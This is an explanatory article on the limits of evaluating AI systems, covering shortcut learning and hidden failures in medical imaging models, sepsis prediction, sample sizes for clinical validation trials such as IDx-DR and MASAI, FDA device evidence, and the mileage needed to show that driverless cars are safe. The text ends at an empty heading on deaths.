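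Goldman and Tsotsos's argument depends more on how people choose test images than on the enormous number of possible images. With a random sample, 10,000 images are enough to estimate average accuracy to within about one percentage point, however many possible images there are. But developers usually collect images by searching the internet or driving where it is convenient. If easy images are more likely to enter the test set, the score will be too high, and collecting more images in the same way won't correct it. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

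The paper also calculates that, with a slightly biased selection, a tester would need half of all possible images to bring the typical error in measured accuracy down to five percentage points. This is much less convincing, because it assumes a correlation of 0.1 between whether an image is chosen and whether the model gets it right. For a billion images out of 10^20, the paper's own bound implies that the correlation can't be greater than about 0.000003. A test set of realistic size therefore could not satisfy the assumption, though biased selection is still a serious problem.

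Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples are sometimes available. A hospital could use every X-ray it took in a year, if it assumes that next year's will be similar. But the results would apply only to that hospital, and random samples are also poor for testing rare situations. If something appears in one street image per 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of missing it.

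The best reply to the argument about combinations is that a model need not see all of them. Zheng and colleagues removed two of their 23 kinds of driving scene from the training data, steering around an obstacle on a fast road and waiting to turn, then tested the model on them. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model made larger errors on these scenes than on similar ones it had trained on. The gap shrank rapidly as the number of demonstrations rose to 2 million, at which point the model did better on the obstacle scenes than on the similar ones. It had learned fast driving and steering around obstacles separately, and could apparently combine them.

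This is encouraging, but Zheng and colleagues only compared the model's predicted paths with recordings of two kinds of scene. They did not test whether the model could combine skills to avoid a crash.

Targeted collection is another way to cope with rare situations, and it worked well in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. A developer looking for wheelchair users could run a rough detector over the fleet's recordings. If one in 20 flagged images shows a wheelchair user, people need to check only 20,000 images to find 1,000 examples. The fleet still has to drive past the wheelchair users, but nobody has to label the other 99.98 million images. The developer must first think to look for wheelchair users, so targeted collection does little about the kinds of hazard that nobody has seen.

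### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the right answer in a particular data set but is not reliably connected to what the model is supposed to recognise. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how much a shortcut can add to a score. The researchers trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from hospitals in Indiana.

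Zech and colleagues tested a network that detects pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined. Its AUC was 0.931, but much of that probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking them by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. When the pneumonia network was tested on each source separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

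They checked this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals but did not improve in Indiana.

Pooling X-rays from two hospitals raised the model's score by providing a shortcut, although pooling is usually meant to make a model more general. The hospitals had different disease rates, so the model could predict disease partly from which hospital an X-ray came from. More X-rays from the same two hospitals would not have removed the shortcut. A developer can remove this shortcut by balancing the disease rates, and can detect it by scoring the model on each hospital separately.

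Models do not always perform worse at a new hospital. Performance at outside hospitals was significantly lower in three of the study's five comparisons. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals scored slightly lower in Indiana, but the difference could have been due to chance, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Changed conditions can also reduce performance within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*. Its AUC was 0.76 on test patients from its original data set, collected up to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended to January 2022. Driving models can also cause distribution shift themselves by drifting out of lane, which is probably why NVIDIA's closed-loop results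 stopped improving.

#### The Epic Sepsis Model, then and now

The first version of the Epic model was in use at hundreds of US hospitals when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert level the researchers used, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

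The model's poor results at Michigan do not necessarily mean that the patients there were unusual. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the problem to how Epic had defined sepsis when developing the model. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had treated the moment when a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. The model was therefore learning to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although the patients who most need an alert are those whose sepsis clinicians have missed.

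The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model can perform well by relying on the doctor's judgment. The Michigan researchers discarded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened, which made it much harder to perform well this way. Training on ten times as many hospital records with the same billing codes would not have changed what the model learned.

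Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic's own tests of the second version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were fairly close to the study's.

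The model may have done well partly because all four health systems had adjusted it using data from their own past patients before switching it on. Wong and colleagues could not say how it would have done without this adjustment. Tuttle and colleagues tested an unadjusted version and got a similar AUC per stay, though they used a slightly different definition of sepsis.

Even after adjustment, the model behaved differently from site to site. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed a setting of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta a setting of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases. With each site's own setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

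Wong and colleagues also left out of the 60% figure any patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the rest means giving a usable warning in about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that no warning was needed, but a hospital that expects the software to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be expecting too much.

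Also, a better version helps only the hospitals that install it. Wong and colleagues report that as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

### Patients hidden by the average

A model can also fail badly on a group of patients within a single hospital without much effect on its overall score. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found such a group in a widely used collection of chest X-rays. They examined a model with an overall AUC of 0.87 for detecting pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse.

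Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients and 0.77 for those without a drain. The model seems to have learned partly to recognise the treatment. It therefore worked better for patients whose doctors already knew about the problem than for patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

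A model for detecting hip fractures showed a smaller difference. It found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test set but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, which are those for which a doctor would most want a second opinion. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of the fractures it missed. If the model had missed every subtle fracture, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

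Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried several ways to find hidden groups of cases. The most direct is to list the important groups in advance and label each test case by group, which is how they found the problem with subtle fractures. This takes a lot of specialists' time and misses any group that nobody thought to list. A radiologist can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes. One radiologist who did this noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. This method can miss small groups, which may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice a pattern.

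Another method automatically sorted the test images into clusters using the model's internal representations, then compared the clusters' error rates. It worked well for pneumothorax, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. It did not usefully separate the known groups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Recent papers suggest the problem remains difficult. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a way to look for hidden groups when patient information is missing, notes that important failures don't always match the categories developers have on record. Checking results by age, sex and hospital is sensible, but it would not have revealed the problem with the chest drains.

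*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering a network's internal descriptions of images may miss differences that affect its accuracy. Training encourages the network to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small variations in how a machine took the image, so these may be missing from the descriptions.

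More data of the same kind can help with subtle fractures, but they make up 6% of cases, so a developer who wants 1,000 of them needs about 17,000 fractures in total. For the pneumothorax model, more data from the same source would contain the same high proportion of drains, so the shortcut would remain. X-rays taken before treatment would be much more useful. If nobody labels the groups, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading average.

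### What happens in the clinic

Thailand had only about 200 retina specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, so a program that could screen eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy looked very useful. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's screening system. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment, with varying skill, and an ophthalmologist reviewed the images.

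The system rejected many of the clinics' photographs as ungradable. A benchmark made up of clear photographs would not count these rejections, even though they can leave cases undetected. For example, if 100 patients have the disease and a system rejects 20% of their photographs, it would assess only 80 of them. If it finds 95% of cases in the photographs it accepts, it would detect 76 of the 100 cases.

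The clinic then has to decide what to do about the 200 patients whose photographs failed. If it sends them all home, the screening programme finds 76% of cases instead of 95%, and would find even fewer if sick patients were harder to photograph, for example because they also have cataracts. If it sends them all to a specialist, the programme can find up to 96%, but 180 healthy people make an unnecessary trip and the specialists have 200 more patients to see.

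Planners need to know how many patients a screening programme will refer, but they cannot work out this workload from the software's accuracy. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand's national screening programme, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for detecting sight-threatening disease. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% needed a referral, because of eye disease, an ungradable photograph or poor eyesight. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not show what would happen if clinics relied on the software alone.

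Adding more clear photographs like those already in the training set would not solve the clinics' problem. Training on poor photographs from the clinics might let the system accept more of them, if the signs of disease are still visible. For photographs the system still rejects, the clinics need better photographs or enough specialists to see the patients.

Hospitals must choose how to deliver sepsis alerts, and that choice can change how well the alerts work even when the model's predictions stay the same. Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts so that staff are not overwhelmed, and found that an eight-hour pause after each alert would substantially reduce the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause and found that patients who later developed sepsis often triggered false alerts early in their stay, which silenced later, correct alerts. Muting lowered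 the hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

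## How many patients does it take to validate a medical system?

The number of patients needed depends much more on how common the disease is and how far the system's true performance exceeds the target than on the size of the model.

### Sensitivity and its margin of error

If a system flags 8 of 10 patients who have a tumour, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. (If testers repeated the study many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true sensitivity at least 95% of the time.) A study with ten such patients is therefore too small to distinguish an excellent system from one that misses half of all tumours.

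With larger samples, the interval extends on each side of the measured sensitivity p by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of diseased patients. For a measured sensitivity of 90%, that is 5.9 percentage points with 100 diseased patients and 2.9 points with 400.

A trial usually has a performance goal, and the system passes if the whole interval lies above it. The planners also choose the trial's power, which is the chance that the system will pass if it is as good as they expect. For a goal p₀, a true sensitivity p₁ and 80% power, the number of diseased patients needed is

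n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, so a system performing exactly at the goal would pass by luck about 2.5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The table uses a goal of 85%.

| True sensitivity | Diseased patients needed | People enrolled if 10% have the disease | People enrolled if 0.6% have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
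| 95% | 79 | 790 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 363 | 3,600 | 60,000 |
| 88% | 1,053 | 10,500 | 176,000 |
| 87% | 2,416 | 24,000 | 403,000 |

The last column roughly matches breast screening, which finds cancer in about five or six of every thousand women. If a developer plans a trial expecting a sensitivity of 90% and the system's actual sensitivity is 87%, the trial will be less than a sixth of the necessary size.

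Specificity is usually easier to measure when the disease is rare. A trial that enrols 3,600 people to find 363 with the disease also includes more than 3,200 without it.

A trial needs many more patients if the system must pass separately in each patient group. Suppose there are four age groups and the true sensitivity is 90% in each. With 363 diseased patients per group, each group has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that all four pass is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 560 diseased patients per group. At 10% prevalence, the trial would have to enrol over 22,000 people, six times as many as a trial that tests only overall sensitivity.

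Validating a system for a small group of patients is even harder. If the group makes up 5% of patients, ordinary recruitment would have to find 7,260 diseased patients to include 363 from that group. Planners can deliberately recruit more people from the group or accept a less precise result.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy and gives a primary care clinic a result without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system that enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no history of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017.

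Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic images, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company from accessing it until the end.

The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. When planning it, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed a true sensitivity of 85% and a true specificity of 82.5%. With these values, the formula above gives 149 people with the disease at 85% power and 682 without it at 90% power, which match the trial's planned numbers.

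| Measure | Value to rule out | Value assumed in planning | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system's estimated sensitivity exceeded the 85% goal, as the paper reports, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial showed only that the true sensitivity is well above 75%. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, showing that it exceeds 85% would take about 2,000 people with the disease, or more than 8,000 participants at the trial's disease rate.

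Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had usable results. The system found 173 of the 198 who had the disease. It found 37 of the 38 with the vision-threatening form and 136 of the other 160 (85%).

The missing results matter in a trial this small. Forty people had no completed reference grading. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%), and the system would still have passed. The system rejected the photographs of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting only those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 83%.

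To find enough people with the disease, the researchers switched partway through to recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, a method called enrichment. About 32% of these participants had the disease, compared with 19% of the rest. The researchers adjusted specificity for this change but not sensitivity, so the system may be slightly less sensitive in an ordinary clinic if these recruits had more obvious disease.

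The trial found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but it was too small to rule out important differences. Black participants made up 28% of those analysed. If they made up the same share of those with the disease, about 56 Black participants had it, and the confidence interval for their sensitivity would extend about nine percentage points each way.

An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. The researchers suggest several reasons. In the laboratory, experts had set the reference standard from the same photographs the software analyzed, so they could not see signs of disease visible only in better images. The trial also used photographs taken by newly trained staff, and it recruited patients as they came instead of selecting them from an archive.

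Even 900 people is a small number compared with the training data. The developers had trained the system's detectors on over a million image patches, and Gulshan and colleagues had used more than 100,000 photographs for a similar task. Training has to set a huge number of adjustable values, but the trial mainly had to estimate two percentages. It also needed fewer patients because the assumed sensitivity was ten points above the value to rule out. More training images might have improved the system and so widened that gap. But as Shamsutdinova and colleagues point out, more training data does not reduce the uncertainty of a test on separate patients.

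Later trials of this kind have stayed small. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another autonomous system, with just over 1,200 patients in total.

### Models that predict a risk

For clinical prediction models, testers also have to check calibration. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

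In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) explain how to calculate the sample size for external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods that supplied none of its training data. As with their method for training data, the tester calculates the number of patients needed for each of several measures and uses the largest.

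Their example is a model that predicts whether adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They assumed that 43% would deteriorate, that the model's AUC was 0.77 and that its predictions were well calibrated.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |
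| AUC | 0.1 | 347 |
| Net benefit of acting on risks above 30% | 0.2 | 407 |

The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme. Net benefit counts the patients the model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects who don't need it.

The study therefore needs 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. An older rule of thumb requires at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, which would take only 233 patients here. Riley and colleagues simulated studies of 100 patients using a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. With so few patients, a hospital could easily reject a good model or trust a bad one.

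Narrowing the interval for the calibration slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients, and Riley and colleagues doubt that the modest improvement would justify recruiting so many. They also recommend calculating the required sample size before obtaining an existing data set, because the data set may be too small to answer the question.

The method requires the tester to assume a value for the model's true performance, which the study is meant to measure. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace each assumed value with a range based on earlier studies. Their method repeatedly draws a possible true performance from that range and simulates a validation study. The tester can then choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of a sufficiently narrow interval.

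Testers can also choose a sample size by asking how likely the study is to show whether using the model, treating everyone or treating no one is the best policy. In a COVID-19 example, this approach suggested considerably smaller samples than were needed to estimate calibration precisely. A hospital doesn't need to know exactly how well a model performs if it is clearly better than the alternatives, but a doctor who wants to tell a patient that their risk is 20% needs the larger study.

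Many researchers have tested their models on too few patients. *powerROC* (2025), which presents a web tool for calculating sample sizes, notes that the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline now requires validation studies to justify the number of patients they use.

### Archived scans and human readers

Instead of recruiting 60,000 people, a developer can test the system on scans of 363 known cancers from a hospital's archive, plus a thousand healthy scans. This retrospective, enriched test is quick and cheap, and it can measure sensitivity and specificity well if the chosen cases resemble those in ordinary use.

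If cancer is more common in a test set than in the population where the system will be used, the test can't directly show how often an alert will be right in that population. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity. If half the test cases have cancer, about 94% of its alerts are correct. In a population where 0.6% have cancer, only about 8% are.

The archive may also lack the cancers that the hospital's radiologists missed, unless it includes several years of follow-up. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used three years of follow-up on 25,000 women randomly selected from each of two British screening centres. The test set excluded women whose cases the developer had already used to set the software's threshold, 10,000 per centre. The study was retrospective, but it avoided most of the problems of an enriched study.

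Even a perfect archive doesn't show how doctors will respond to the software. For that, developers can run a multi-reader study, in which several doctors read the same scans with and without the software's help. The result depends on which doctors take part as well as on the scans. If R readers each read N scans, the uncertainty in the average benefit is roughly

standard error = √(r²/R + s²/N),

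where r measures how much the benefit varies between readers and s how much it varies between scans. Suppose the software raises sensitivity by five points on average, but the benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of six points. With five readers, the interval extends at least 5.3 points each way, however many scans they read, so the study probably couldn't show that the software helps at all. With 20 readers and plenty of scans, it would extend about 2.6 points.

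The same calculation applies to hospitals, so adding patients from one hospital can't make up for testing at too few.

Multi-reader studies seem to be uncommon among authorised products. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (2025) found that 56 of the 717 devices it examined (8%) were tested with a human in the loop.

### The MASAI trial

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether software could safely reduce this work. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination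 without the software.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) expected the software's risk scores to influence radiologists, making them less likely to recall low-risk women and less likely to miss cancer in high-risk women. Running the software on archived scans would not have measured this effect.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

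MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it had to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, partly because the software would save radiologists' time. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new method's interval cancer rate to the old one's had to lie below 1.2.

The trial also had a planned safety check after 80,000 women, when the researchers could have stopped it if the software group's cancer detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group, and the software group had 44% fewer readings.

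Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results for about 106,000 women.

| Result | With the software | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

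The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software passed narrowly. The trial found fewer interval cancers with the software, but the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result under a heading about fewer missed cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

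If each group had had the same number of interval cancers, the interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.35, and the trial would have failed. A standard approximation gives the number of events a non-inferiority trial needs if the two methods are equally good:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.2)² ≈ 940.

At 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, that would take about 540,000 women. Lång and colleagues had calculated that 100,000 women would give at least 80% power, which suggests they expected the software to reduce interval cancers by around a fifth. If the two methods were equally good, a trial of MASAI's size would have had less than a one in four chance of passing.

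The improvement in sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with the software, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, but some might never have harmed the patient. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity. The expert panel thinks the extra detection is probably a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

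Measuring patient outcomes takes far more people than measuring accuracy because most participants never have the outcome. MASAI's 106,000 women included roughly 775 with cancer, of whom 175 had interval cancers. The researchers also had to detect a fairly small difference between two groups, each with its own random variation. They needed two groups because a woman's mammogram can follow only one reading procedure in practice, whereas an accuracy study can give every patient both the new test and the reference standard.

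Deaths are harder to study than interval cancers. The planners of a British trial of mammography from age 40 wanted to randomise 195,000 women to detect a 20% reduction in breast cancer deaths over ten years, according to *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40*. They had trouble recruiting new centres, so they stopped at 160,921 women, which lowered the trial's power from 80% to 73%.

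MASAI was a large trial, but its results may not apply everywhere. All the mammograms were read at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, and the trial used one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. A clinic with less experienced staff could get different results if it gave most mammograms only one reading.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

Few authorised devices have been tested in a trial like MASAI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Nine of the 34 trials had fewer than 100 participants, and nine had more than 500.

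These counts are probably too low, because the researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, which may omit some trials run by manufacturers or hospitals. Even if there were several times as many trials, most devices would still not have one.

Testing at several sites has become more common, but prospective testing, in which researchers recruit patients and then run the device, has not. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract study details from 1,227 FDA summaries. The share describing tests at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share describing prospective tests stayed at around 10%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the model agreed with human reviewers on whether testing was prospective for 90% of a sample of 78 devices.

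*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) reviewed all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. As RAPS (2025) reported, manufacturers stated in almost a quarter of submissions that they had done no clinical performance study, and in almost another 20% it was unclear whether they had. Devices can reach the US market without such a study because most qualify by being substantially equivalent to an existing device.

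The studies described in summaries are often small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices cleared by 2023. Among the summaries that gave these details, the median sample size was 300 and the median number of sites was four. More than half of all the summaries gave no sample size, and 82% did not give the number of sites. The survey is ambiguous about whether the samples were for training or testing.

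In a test of 300 patients, the precision of the sensitivity estimate depends on how many of them have the disease. If 150 do and the measured sensitivity is 90%, the 95% confidence interval extends about five percentage points each way. If only 30 do, it extends about 11 points, so the true sensitivity could be below 80%.

Limited clinical evidence may also lead to more recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 authorised devices, 60 of which had been recalled at least once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved products without clinical validation. This is concerning, but so many devices lack clinical validation that they would account for a large share of recalls even if validation made no difference.

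## How many miles does it take to show that a driverless car is safe?

Showing that a driverless car is safe takes anywhere from under two million miles to many billions, depending on which crashes are counted and how much safer the car is than human drivers. Waymo has driven over 270 million driverless miles, enough to show a large reduction in injuries but not yet in deaths.

### The zero-failure rule

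The simplest case is a fleet that has had no failures at all. Let r be the chance of a failure, such as a death, in any one mile. If that chance is the same for every mile, the probability of driving m miles without a failure is

(1 − r)^m ≈ e^(−rm).

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r, the fleet needs a clean record so long that a fleet with a failure rate of exactly r would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives

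m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

The same rule works in medicine: 300 uses of a device without a failure show that it fails less than 1% of the time.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to US road deaths. The rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

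Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One death wouldn't show that the fleet was worse than human drivers, but the fleet would have to drive farther to show that it was better. It would need 435 million miles with only one death, or 578 million with two.

### Measuring a rate and showing an improvement

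Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate. After x failures, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96/√x times the measured rate on each side. Measuring the rate to within 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and 80% power, takes

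m = r₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁)]²

miles, where r₀ is the human failure rate and r₁ is the fleet's. The report gives these results:

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
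| Show the rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If the fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would need to drive 215 billion miles to show it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show through road driving alone that a car is safe enough to release, and recommended adding methods such as simulation and accelerated testing.

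The largest distances come from assuming a small improvement. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 580 million miles for the same confidence and power. (The formula above would give less than 180 million, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. It uses an approximation that works only with about 30 or more failures.)

The death rate from human driving also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so human drivers may improve during the decades a driverless fleet takes to beat the old rate.

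### Waymo's record

In 2025, Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million rider-only miles, meaning miles driven with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle. Its later updates use the same methods. Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million miles through March, and the next update, on Waymo's safety page, covers 271.3 million through June.

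The table compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the estimated human crash rate.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
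| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain reductions this large. The count of three serious crashes is the least certain, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify them and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. A few late reports could change the percentage noticeably, though it would take dozens to bring Waymo up to the human rate.

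The improvement also varies greatly by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo.

### Atlanta, with and without enough miles

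The data for a single city can be much weaker. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so the chance of having none at the human rate is

e^(−1.2) = 30%.

A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had this perfect record nearly a third of the time.

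Airbag and injury crashes are far more common. In Atlanta, Waymo had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and both results were statistically significant. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 15 airbag crashes over 5.4 million miles, but it had about one. The chance of so few at that rate is about one in 200,000.

By June the Atlanta fleet had driven 8.6 million miles, still with no serious crash on record. The chance that a fleet with the human rate of serious crashes would do the same had fallen to about 15%. The zero-failure rule requires roughly 14 million miles in Atlanta.

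According to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding car hit an SUV in October and then struck a Waymo that had stopped to yield. Two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries. If the police report classifies either injury as serious, the crash will count as a serious crash, and Waymo will need about 22 million miles in Atlanta, with no further serious crash, to show that its rate is below human drivers'.

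### Deaths

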